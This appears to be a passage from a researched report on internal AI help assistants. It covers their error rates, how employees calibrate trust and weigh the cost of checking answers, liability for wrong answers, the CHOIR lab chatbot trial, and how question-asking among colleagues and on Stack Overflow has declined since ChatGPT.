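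The developers' solution was to make the model copy passages before it writes an answer. A program then breaks each passage into overlapping five-word sequences and looks for them in the cited document. If more than 70% match, it keeps the whole passage. If fewer match, it keeps only the matching part, and if none do, it searches the other retrieved documents for the true source. The model writes its answer from the passages the program kept, and an employee who clicks on a citation sees the exact text highlighted.

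On about 500 questions from the pilot, the share of answers with invented links fell from 18% to zero with the larger of two models. The share that cited at least one document the experts considered sufficient rose from 73% to 93%. The extra steps added about two seconds. But an answer that accurately quoted an outdated policy would pass this test, and Kabra and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct.

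A source that seems to support the answer should therefore reduce an employee's doubt only a little. Suppose the clerk can check the source in three minutes, and this catches 40% of errors. The check is worth 19 minutes, so the clerk should do it. If the source seems to support the answer, the chance of error falls from 10% to about 6%. Asking the colleague is then still worth 27 minutes, provided the colleague catches the remaining errors as reliably as those the check would catch.

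### How often are document-based assistants wrong?

The published evidence closest to an internal help channel comes from AIDA, an assistant that Amazon's employees use for questions about HR, IT and expenses. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AIDA gave employees what they wanted. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) covers an assistant for the public that answers from official guidance. For *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 1,000 real exchanges with one company's chatbots.

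Other studies used questions written for testing. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) has 500 questions about a generated collection of about 500,000 messages, tickets and other documents from an imaginary technology company. *Orbit AI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test with 80 questions. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tests a Microsoft system on FinanceBench, a public set of questions about companies' financial documents.

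| Assistant | Error rate | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal research tools, 2024 (Magesh and colleagues) | 17–33% | A false statement, or a source that doesn't support the answer |
| Amazon's AIDA, 2025 | 22% of employees' goals | Any unsatisfactory reply along the way |
| GOV.UK Chat, 2026 | 10% | Falling short of any standard for published guidance |
| One company's chatbots, 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | 9% with one policy, 29% with several | A reply that annotators judged wrong |
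| GPT-5.4 on an imaginary company, 2026 (Sun and colleagues) | 31–49% | Not matching the reference answer |
| Orbit AI, 2026 | 14% | A wrong answer |
| AgenticRAG, 2026 | 8% | A wrong answer |

The rates aren't directly comparable, and not every error would mislead an employee. Many of GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. At Amazon, a goal counted as failed even if the employee got the right answer after rewording the question. Retrieval failure was the most common cause, accounting for 164 of the 427 failed goals. However, three language models did most of the grading at Amazon, and Piskala and colleagues warn that their method may undercount fluent but false answers.

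Assistants have improved. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest test to 90%, and AIDA's success rate rose from 64% to 78% between February and April 2025. Models newer than those in the table are now available, so a well-set-up assistant may now do better than these figures.

The choice of search method can greatly affect how often the assistant is right. With GPT-5.4 writing the answers each time, Sun and colleagues got 69% correct using keyword search and 51% using vector search. When the questions described something in different words from the document, none of the three methods they tested got more than 45% right. That could be a problem for new employees, who don't yet know the firm's names for things. With all three methods, the system correctly identified when the answer was missing from the collection, but there were only 20 such questions, too few to rule out an error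 rate of 10%.

Questions that involve several policies are also riskier. An employee on a fixed-term contract who asks about parental leave before moving abroad may need an answer that combines three sets of rules. Almost half of the exchanges that Liu and colleagues audited involved more than one policy. They also built a test that required chatbots to satisfy several policies in one reply, for example by giving product information while withholding medical advice. Error rates ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When five of the models were tested on the same requirements one at a time, they made errors in only 2–4% of cases. The researchers chose the combinations to expose failures, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

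If the clerk's question involved several policies and the answer had a 29% chance of being wrong, it would be worth spending up to 125 minutes to check it. Even the two-hour search would then be just about worthwhile.

An employee can often recognize a risky question without knowing the assistant's error rate. The digital agency dxw spent three months testing assistants with a central team at England's Department for Education that answers regional officers' questions about policy. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) concludes that the assistants couldn't answer questions that needed judgement, local context or a discussion with another team. The assistants also seemed less useful when their documents covered many parts of a complex subject. They worked better as research tools for the experts, who could combine the relevant passage of national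 guidance with what they knew about a place.

### Too much trust and too little

Employees' trust is well calibrated if they accept the assistant's answers when it is likely to be right and check them when it isn't. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people do this when checking is easy. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

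Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. They decided mainly based on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the particular answer. Some of those who always checked wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. By the checking rule, skipping the check was reasonable, and the same people might be more careful with their own pension. But low stakes can't explain why participants randomly given a chatbot with a warm, friendly manner agreed with its wrong answers more often than those given a neutral one. A firm that makes its assistant friendlier may therefore make employees more likely to accept its mistakes.

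Much less evidence comes from workplaces. *When Trust Reduces Critical Thinking* (Valentini and Ravarini, 2026) proposes interviews with employees and managers about trust in workplace chatbots but has no findings yet. Amazon's records provide indirect evidence. About 22% of employees' goals failed, yet employees gave negative feedback in only 0.9% of sessions with a single question and 2.65% of longer ones. Some employees may have believed a wrong answer, and others may have noticed the failure but not bothered to report it. Either way, a firm can't use the number of complaints to estimate the number of errors.

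Help desk staff may overestimate how much employees distrust the assistant, because they hear from employees who have noticed a problem but seldom from those who trusted a wrong answer and carried on. Todd Moore, a vice president at the technology company Thales, told IT Brew that someone who calls the desk "has already started to lose trust in the AI itself".

Publishing an overall error rate would only partly help. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, that rate works out to about 19%. An employee who applied it to every question would trust the chatbots too little when one policy applied and too much when several did. Separate rates for different kinds of question would be more useful. But firms rarely give employees even an overall rate, and neither IBM nor Uber has published one for its assistant.

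### Human experts make mistakes too

People can also distrust an assistant simply because it is a machine. An employee can test for this by asking whether they would check the same answer from a colleague who was wrong just as often. If not, the doubt may be mere aversion, and the assistant may compare well with a colleague.

In 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Six large law firms helped write the questions and reference answers. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI and had two weeks to respond. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

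The AI products scored 78–81% for accuracy. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a Business Wire press release about Alexi, one of the products. On an overall score that also covered the quality of sources and presentation, the products got 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers did better than the products on four of the ten question types, particularly where context and judgement mattered.

The lawyers may have lost points because their answers were shorter and left out details that the reference answers included. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication, which might have removed poor results, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of them. Still, the study is good evidence that employees shouldn't assume a professional's answer is more accurate. It is weaker evidence about an internal expert who wrote the policy in question, or who knows which exceptions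 the firm has made.

The checking rule can allow for fallible experts. An expert may miss errors, which lowers d, and may also reject a correct answer. If f is the share of correct answers that the expert rejects and M is the cost of each such mistake, the check is worth

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M

Suppose the clerk's colleague catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct answers, and each wrong rejection wastes two hours. The check now saves about 28 minutes on average instead of 43, so asking a ten-minute question is still worthwhile. But if the colleague has answered few tax questions for years, they might catch only half the errors and reject one correct answer in five. The check would then save only about two minutes, less than the ten it takes, and the clerk would do better to trust the assistant.

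A firm's experts can therefore become so unreliable that employees are right not to consult them. This would be a poor reason to conclude that the firm never needed experts. The assistant would make mistakes at the same rate as before, but nobody could easily catch them any more.

Employees also have reasons to prefer a colleague who is no more accurate than the assistant. They may know from experience which subjects the colleague is good at. The colleague may know something about their situation that they didn't think to mention. And if the answer turns out to be wrong, the colleague can confirm having given it.

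### Who answers for a wrong answer?

An employee's incentive to check depends on who will bear the loss. If the clerk would be blamed for the wrong tax code, they might think two hours of searching is worthwhile, even though it wastes the firm's money. If nobody would blame them, even a ten-minute check might seem like too much trouble.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a customer. The airline's chatbot told a traveller that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, but linked to a page that said he couldn't, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Opening the link would have been an easy way to catch the error, and the airline argued that he could have done so. A Canadian tribunal nevertheless held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Your chatbot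 your responsibility*.

The ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when a firm's internal assistant gives an employee a wrong answer, and there appears to be no published ruling on that question. Inside a firm, the employer can require staff to verify answers, and the loss may fall on the firm rather than on the person who asked.

Disputes over employee benefits are probably the most likely to reach a court, because a wrong answer can leave an employee with a large bill. Nayya's *The Hidden Liability of "DIY" Benefits AI* cites *Winkelspecht*, a US case in which an employee relied on a temporary HR worker's wrong assurance about insurance cover, and the plan's documents were not entirely clear. Nayya, which sells AI software for benefits, argues that an employer could be liable in the same way for its chatbot. But it doesn't make clear what the court decided, writing both that a court "can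 potentially" hold an employer liable in such a case and that this employer was "on the hook".

Employers and employees may also expect each other to check the AI's advice. Nayya surveyed nearly 1,000 US employees and over 100 HR professionals in April 2026. According to BriefGlance's *AI Benefits Advice Costs Employees Thousands, Posing New Risks for Employers* (2026), employees who got bad advice from AI largely held their employer accountable, while many employers assumed that employees would verify it. More than a quarter of the employees who followed incorrect advice faced unexpected costs of at least $100. These figures are weak evidence of how often a firm's own assistant causes such losses, because the survey concerned general AI tools, which can't see an employer's benefits plan, and Nayya sells an alternative to them.

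Some organizations assign someone to check the assistant's answers, while others leave that to whoever asked. Bloomberg warns employees that its assistant can be wrong, and GOV.UK Chat encourages people to double-check. At Citizens Advice, a British charity, clients always speak to a human adviser, who uses an assistant called Caddy while helping them. A supervisor must review every answer Caddy writes, according to Stanford Law School.

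*Caddy*, an account from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives a rare figure for how long such a check takes. The Caddy assistant took about four minutes to produce an answer and get it back from a supervisor, and in a randomized trial supervisors passed 80% of the answers without changes. The other 20% weren't necessarily wrong, since a supervisor might just have improved the wording. At four minutes per check, with the clerk's values for p and d, reviewing an answer is worthwhile if a mistake would be worse than losing about 44 minutes. A mistake in advice about somebody's rent or benefits could easily be that serious.

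A warning is enough for questions about meeting rooms or printers, where reviewing every answer would be excessive. But a firm that tells employees to verify important answers also largely determines how hard that is, and IBM made it harder when it closed its HR phone line and mailbox. A firm could instead name the responsible expert beside each answer and promise not to penalize employees who follow the assistant in good faith. Employees would still be wise to save a copy of any answer that affects their pay or benefits, because the assistant may give a different one after the policy changes.

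## Questions that no longer reach other people: Anthropic, university labs and Stack Overflow

In an open help channel, everyone can read both the question and the reply. An employee who asks an assistant in private can save the answer and point to it later, but nobody else learns from it. A firm whose employees ask this way may lose the benefit of shared answers, even if every answer is correct.

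### What other people get from an open question

Suppose an engineer posts in a channel with 60 members that the nightly sales report has been failing since Monday. A colleague replies that the finance team renamed a database column and explains how to update the report. Other engineers who read this can fix their own reports before anyone complains, much as Xerox's technicians learned from each other's repair stories. The finance team finds out that its announcement didn't reach the people who needed it. Anyone who searches for the error next month will find the fix, its date and the name of somebody who understands it.

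Now suppose five engineers with the same problem each ask an assistant in private. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this pattern on software teams, where people ask their AI agents the same question five times and get five slightly different answers. An assistant that can read the code might find the renamed column within a minute, quicker than waiting for a colleague. But the finance team would never hear that its announcement had failed, and would probably announce the next change the same way.

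Questions posted openly also take up people's time. If all 60 members spend 20 seconds on the post, they use 20 minutes in total, probably more than the reply took to write. Recorded answers are also less useful now, since few people will search for last month's fix if an assistant can work it out again in seconds. A firm therefore loses fairly little when employees privately ask things that the assistant reliably gets right. It loses much more when the assistant can't answer or answers wrongly, because experts would have learned from those questions what they needed to explain.

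### Anthropic's staff ask Claude first

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about their use of Claude, the AI model it develops, and interviewed 53 of them. One of the more prominent themes in the interviews was that people now asked Claude questions before asking colleagues.

One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude, but they also asked far more questions than before. The number of questions reaching colleagues may therefore have fallen by less than 80–90%. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week, and now asks 30 in total with 85% going to Claude, still asks colleagues four or five. They would have to ask about 67 a week in total for colleagues to get ten again.

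The questions that still reach people are probably harder. Another employee depended on their team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial. About half of the staff said their team collaborated as it always had.

Staff disagreed about what this meant for mentoring. Some were glad not to take up a colleague's time, and several pointed out that Claude could coach junior staff in place of senior engineers. Others missed working with people, and one disliked how often colleagues answered questions with "have you asked Claude?" If that response becomes normal, a team can lose its human help channel without anyone deciding to close it. A senior engineer said "It's been sad that more junior people don't come to me ...", but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster by asking Claude.

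Anthropic didn't test whether they learn faster, and some other interviews give reasons for doubt. One person explained that an engineer tracking down a hard bug reads a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help with the bug but teaches them how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less about the system. Another person now relied on AI to explain new tools and could no longer recall the details instantly when talking to teammates, so the teammates also lost the immediate answers they used to get.

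Senior engineers also stop seeing what confuses juniors and lose a chance to catch mistakes. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior might suggest. Seeing the problem took experience, and a junior who got the same proposal in a private chat might have used it.

The study is only moderate evidence. About half the respondents answered posts in Slack channels, and the rest were the 31% who replied to direct messages, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Respondents were not anonymous and worked for the company that sells Claude, so they had a reason to exaggerate its benefits, which makes their regrets a little more believable. Anthropic didn't report how many questions staff posted in its Slack channels before and after they began using Claude, which would have been the most direct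 measure. Its models have improved since August 2025, so staff probably take even more questions to them now.

### How CHOIR passes questions to people

An assistant can also be designed to bring other people into the conversation. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CHOIR* with a Slack chatbot for university research labs, which lose knowledge whenever a student graduates.

Before building the chatbot, the researchers interviewed 11 professors and four graduate students. The professors were tired of repeating themselves, and seven had written documents for their labs, including one of more than 80 pages. But some wanted to keep answering certain questions in person. One professor said that when a student asks how many hours to work each week, the number matters less than why the student is asking. If a chatbot replied with the number, the professor would not find out that the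 student had asked, or why.

CHOIR combines a RAG assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a way to get missing answers from people. In the trial, for instance, a new PhD student wanted to know when the first stipend payment would arrive, a question that felt awkward to put to a supervisor. CHOIR can handle such a question as follows:

1. The student asks CHOIR, either in a private message or in a channel. CHOIR searches the lab's documents. If they don't cover the question, it says so and shows the most closely related passages.
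2. The student can then share the question and CHOIR's reply, either in a question-and-answer channel or with selected people. The student can remain anonymous, in which case CHOIR passes the replies back.
3. Somebody who knows the answer replies. Any member of the lab can then mention CHOIR in the conversation, and it drafts an addition to the documents from the last ten messages.
4. The head of the lab receives the draft, along with the name of the person who suggested it. CHOIR proposes a file and marks what would change. The head can edit, approve or reject the addition.
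5. If the head approves, CHOIR updates the file and announces this in the original channel. The next new student who asks will get the answer immediately.

The second step is the weak point because CHOIR doesn't automatically send unanswered questions to anyone. A gap in the documents stays hidden unless the student shares the question or asks somebody directly.

### What the lab heads didn't see

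Lee and colleagues ran CHOIR for a month in the summer of 2025 with four lab heads and 18 students in four labs. The students asked 95 questions. The lab heads asked 12, partly to check updates or to show students where to find something. CHOIR answered 45 of the 107 questions (42%) from the documents, and the other 62 revealed gaps in them.

Students shared only 11 of their 95 questions, six of them anonymously. Some students were afraid of looking stupid or lazy for not having read the manual, and some didn't want to bother people. Two of the lab heads wondered whether anyone was using CHOIR, and were surprised when the researchers showed them the figures. One of them pointed out that professors can't clear up confusion they don't know about.

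A short calculation shows how easily a gap can stay hidden. If each student who runs into it shares the question with probability s, the chance that at least one of n students does so is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 11/95, the chance is 12% for one student, 46% for five and 71% for ten. Reaching 90% takes 19 students, more than any of these labs had, whereas in an open channel others can see a question once one student asks it. The formula assumes that students decide independently, but they may all keep quiet about an embarrassing topic. On the other hand, it doesn't count questions that students took straight to a professor or a senior student instead of using CHOIR's sharing feature, as several did.

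In one lab, unlike the others, students asked CHOIR all their questions in an open channel, and the head of the lab wrote far more documentation.

| Lab | Documents before the trial | Where students mostly asked | Document updates | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | None | In the open | 19 | 1,153 |
| Human–computer interaction | Yes | In private | 5 | 262 |
| Physical ergonomics | None | In private | 1 | 109 |
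| Human–computer interaction, led by one of the researchers | Yes | In private | 13 | 470 |

The software engineering students asked only 14 of the 95 student questions, yet their lab made half of all the updates. The ergonomics lab also started without a handbook but made only one update, so that doesn't explain the difference. With only one lab of each kind, the difference could easily come from the people involved. The software engineering students said they knew each other well and weren't embarrassed to ask. Opening a help channel may not be enough for a firm whose employees hardly know each other, because they may not feel safe enough to use it.

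Lee and colleagues had no comparison group, and the month fell in the summer, when new students were arriving with many questions. A newer language model might have written better answers, but it couldn't have known the date of the first stipend payment either, because nobody had written it down.

### Capturing answers from chat

The head of the software engineering lab made all 19 updates by editing the documents directly rather than using CHOIR's drafting feature. This suggests that seeing the questions mattered more than having software to record the answers. Across the four labs, only 11 of the 38 updates went through CHOIR.

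The feature worked well when a lab head took charge of it. In one case, the head of the first human–computer interaction lab answered a question and asked senior students to add what they knew. One did, and the head had CHOIR record the fuller answer. The students knew more about the subject than the lab head, but they hadn't thought to document it until somebody asked.

Only three students tried to start updates themselves, with five updates in total. One noticed that CHOIR had given the wrong code for a required course and corrected it, which the student could do only by already knowing the right code. Others worried that a mistake would stay in the documents and, as one said, "mislead all the students". Some felt that their own experience, for example with funding, was too particular to help others. Xerox's designers encountered a similar reluctance with Eureka.

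Software could save people effort by recording what they already do. When an expert corrects an assistant's draft before sending it, most systems keep at most the final text. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* proposes a standard record of what the expert changed and why, so that developers could look for the assistant's repeated mistakes. The protocol is still a draft, and its benefits are untested. Cornelißen suggests a simpler approach for software teams, which is to write down any result that took more than five minutes to get from an AI agent, either in the wiki or in a project file that the agent reads. This would help, but people would need to remember to do it just when they want to get back to work.

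A firm can also recover some information from the assistant's records. One student in the trial suggested a weekly summary of questions for the professor, with names and other identifying details removed. Uber's tool for finding gaps in its documentation does something similar with the questions Genie answered badly. But removing names gives little protection in a small group, because in a lab with one new student, everyone can guess who asked about the first stipend. Lee and colleagues warn that such records could become workplace surveillance, and another student wanted to be able to opt out. If employees think their manager reads their questions, they may ask a chatbot outside the firm instead, where no expert will see the questions.

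### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The largest public record of people no longer asking each other for help comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, reduced activity there.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) used a difference-in-differences comparison of Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics question sites, all places where the researchers expected ChatGPT to be a poorer substitute. They estimated that Stack Overflow had 15.6% fewer weekly posts than it would have had if it had followed the trend on the other sites. The later journal version, by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, put the fall at 25% within six months, according to *Programming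 Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

In a column in Communications of the ACM, Burtch, Lee and Chen estimate that by late March 2023 ChatGPT had reduced daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12%, and weekly questions on its 50 most popular topics by more than 10% per topic. They also found that answers had become worse. The evidence on quality is mixed, though, because the 2023 paper found no meaningful change in the quality of posts, judging by users' votes.

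Burtch and colleagues repeated the analysis for Reddit communities covering the same technologies and found almost no decline. They think this is because people use Stack Overflow purely to exchange information but also go to Reddit for company, which ChatGPT is less able to provide.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They followed 26 Reddit communities where people ask practical questions, for example about law, personal finance or computer trouble, and 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where a chatbot has less to answer. They compared the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. They also collected earlier estimates, including Xue and colleagues' for Stack Overflow and Gao and Hahn's for Reddit.

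| Study | Community | Compared with | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* | Stack Overflow | Four similar sites | −15.6% |
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Other activity within Stack Overflow | −14% on average |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
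| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities | +5.1% |

The rise of 5.1% could be due to chance, but the result rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones, so Ibrahim and Zaki used AI-detection software to estimate how much the share of such posts had grown. They estimated that it had grown by 2–3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That is probably too little to hide a fall of 8.3%, though some of their margins of error allow for it.

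They also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and often found apparent effects as large as the published ones. For instance, communities where people ask questions out of curiosity had 18% fewer posts after ChatGPT's release, relative to the hobby communities. But they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years, so a researcher who looked only at the months around the release would have attributed an existing decline to ChatGPT.

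### How far Stack Overflow has fallen

Stack Overflow's decline began long before ChatGPT, and many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were harsh to beginners. But the later figures, which Cornelißen took from the site's public database, make it hard to believe that this is the main cause.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
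| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

From the peak to ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by an average of 7% a year. Since then it has fallen by about 71% a year. At the old rate, people would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The figures are approximate because the database leaves out deleted questions and its counts change over time. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives 1,076 for June 2026. Corrections of this kind are too small to explain a 99% fall.

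Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a smaller estimate in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. They found that by November 2025, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the level projected from the two years before ChatGPT. Over roughly the same period, the share of developers in the site's annual survey who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

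Easy questions declined faster than hard ones. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of questions about Python, the most common language on the site, by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic. Three years later, only 7% were, while the share of advanced questions had risen from about 15% to 54%. But if the same shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell, from roughly 16,000 a month to 2,200, while basic ones fell from 37,000 to fewer than 300.

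Beginners used to learn from those easy questions, including ones other people had asked. They may not miss the questions if an assistant explains the same things well. But answering easy questions was also a way for less experienced programmers to start helping others, and hardly any of those questions are left.

Experienced contributors seem to be leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the best reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate (The News International, *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds*, 2026).

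Stack Overflow's head of community rejects the idea that the site is dying and argues that people are mistaking a change in how they reach knowledge for its loss, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company has a point, since the old answers are still online and AI models have been trained on them. But an answer from 2019 can't explain a fault in software released in 2026. AI developers can train models on documentation and code instead, though it isn't yet clear how well these make up for the missing conversations. A similar problem arises with customer-support experts whose answers were used as training data, but here the experts may never write an answer.

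### Why a company is different from Stack Overflow

Burtch and colleagues think private company forums could decline in the same way, but they didn't study any. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* infers from the fall in public traffic that programmers now prefer to ask their companies' internal language models. That is plausible, but traffic to a public website can't show where its former users went. Nobody appears to have published monthly counts for a company's internal channels that would settle the matter.

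The decline may be slower inside a firm, because ChatGPT is most useful on subjects that people have written about extensively in public. Burtch and colleagues found smaller declines for proprietary technologies than for open-source tools and general-purpose languages, and Han and colleagues found the same for rarer programming languages. No public text explains why a particular firm's sales report fails on Mondays, so employees still have to ask each other. A firm removes much of this protection when it connects an assistant to its internal documents, code and chat.

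Firms also pay people to answer questions, so an engineer on call has to stay and handle whatever comes in, whereas a volunteer who gets bored with Stack Overflow can leave. The engineer will get less practice as questions decline, but employees will still have someone to ask until the firm decides it no longer needs the rota.

It is less clear how the Reddit results apply to a firm's internal channel. Coworkers usually know each other, so the channel may have some of the social ties that Burtch and colleagues credit for Reddit's resilience. But coworkers, unlike strangers on Reddit, may also influence each other's promotions, which could discourage them from asking questions publicly. In the CHOIR trial, knowing the readers made the software engineering students comfortable asking in the open, but some students in the other labs asked in private because they worried about what the people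 around them would think.

The most useful difference is that a firm can keep the questions employees ask its assistant. It can use them to learn which subjects confuse people, provided that someone has time to read them and employees haven't moved to a chatbot outside its control. Stack Overflow can't do this for its former users because it can't see what they ask ChatGPT.

### A simulation of teams that learn, then forget

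If colleagues talk to each other less, the effect on a team may take months to appear. In *AI-human learning systems* (2025), Edward Anderson of the University of Texas at Austin, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis explored this with a computer simulation of five years of work in a team with an AI system. They based their assumptions on earlier research on software engineers.

The McCombs School of Business's *AI: Not Always a Team Player* summarizes the model, which tracks what individuals know, what the team knows collectively and what the AI has learned. Individual and collective learning depend on each other, and the team gradually forgets its shared knowledge unless it keeps learning. AI helps people get better at their own jobs, which at first also helps the team. But they become so specialized that they have trouble explaining their work to each other, and their shared understanding of the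 project decays.

With typical settings, the team's productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level within six months. It then declined, and three years later it was three times the starting level. The team's collective knowledge had started to shrink after only five weeks.

Productivity can keep rising while shared knowledge falls, as in a simplified example where productivity is individual skill multiplied by shared understanding. The table's timing and last two productivity figures match the simulation, and the other numbers are invented.

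| Time | Individual skill | Shared understanding | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five weeks | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Six months | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Three years later | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

Between five weeks and six months, the team's shared understanding falls from 3 to 2.5, but its productivity doubles. A manager who looked only at output during that time would see no reason to worry.

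The simulation shows that such a decline is possible under its assumptions, but nobody has observed a real team whose productivity rose twelvefold and then fell by three-quarters. Even at the end, the simulated team produced three times as much as it had at the start, which many firms would accept. The cause also differs slightly from the one in the other cases, because the simulated colleagues drift apart as they specialize, not because an assistant answers their questions. The two causes could reinforce each other, since people who specialize have fewer questions for their colleagues, and people who ask fewer questions know less about what their colleagues do.

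Anderson suggests that teams may need to spend more time in meetings, or occasionally shuffle duties so that people see more than their own speciality. A support rota like the Ministry of Justice's already provides some of this exposure, because the engineer on duty sees questions about parts of the platform that other people built.
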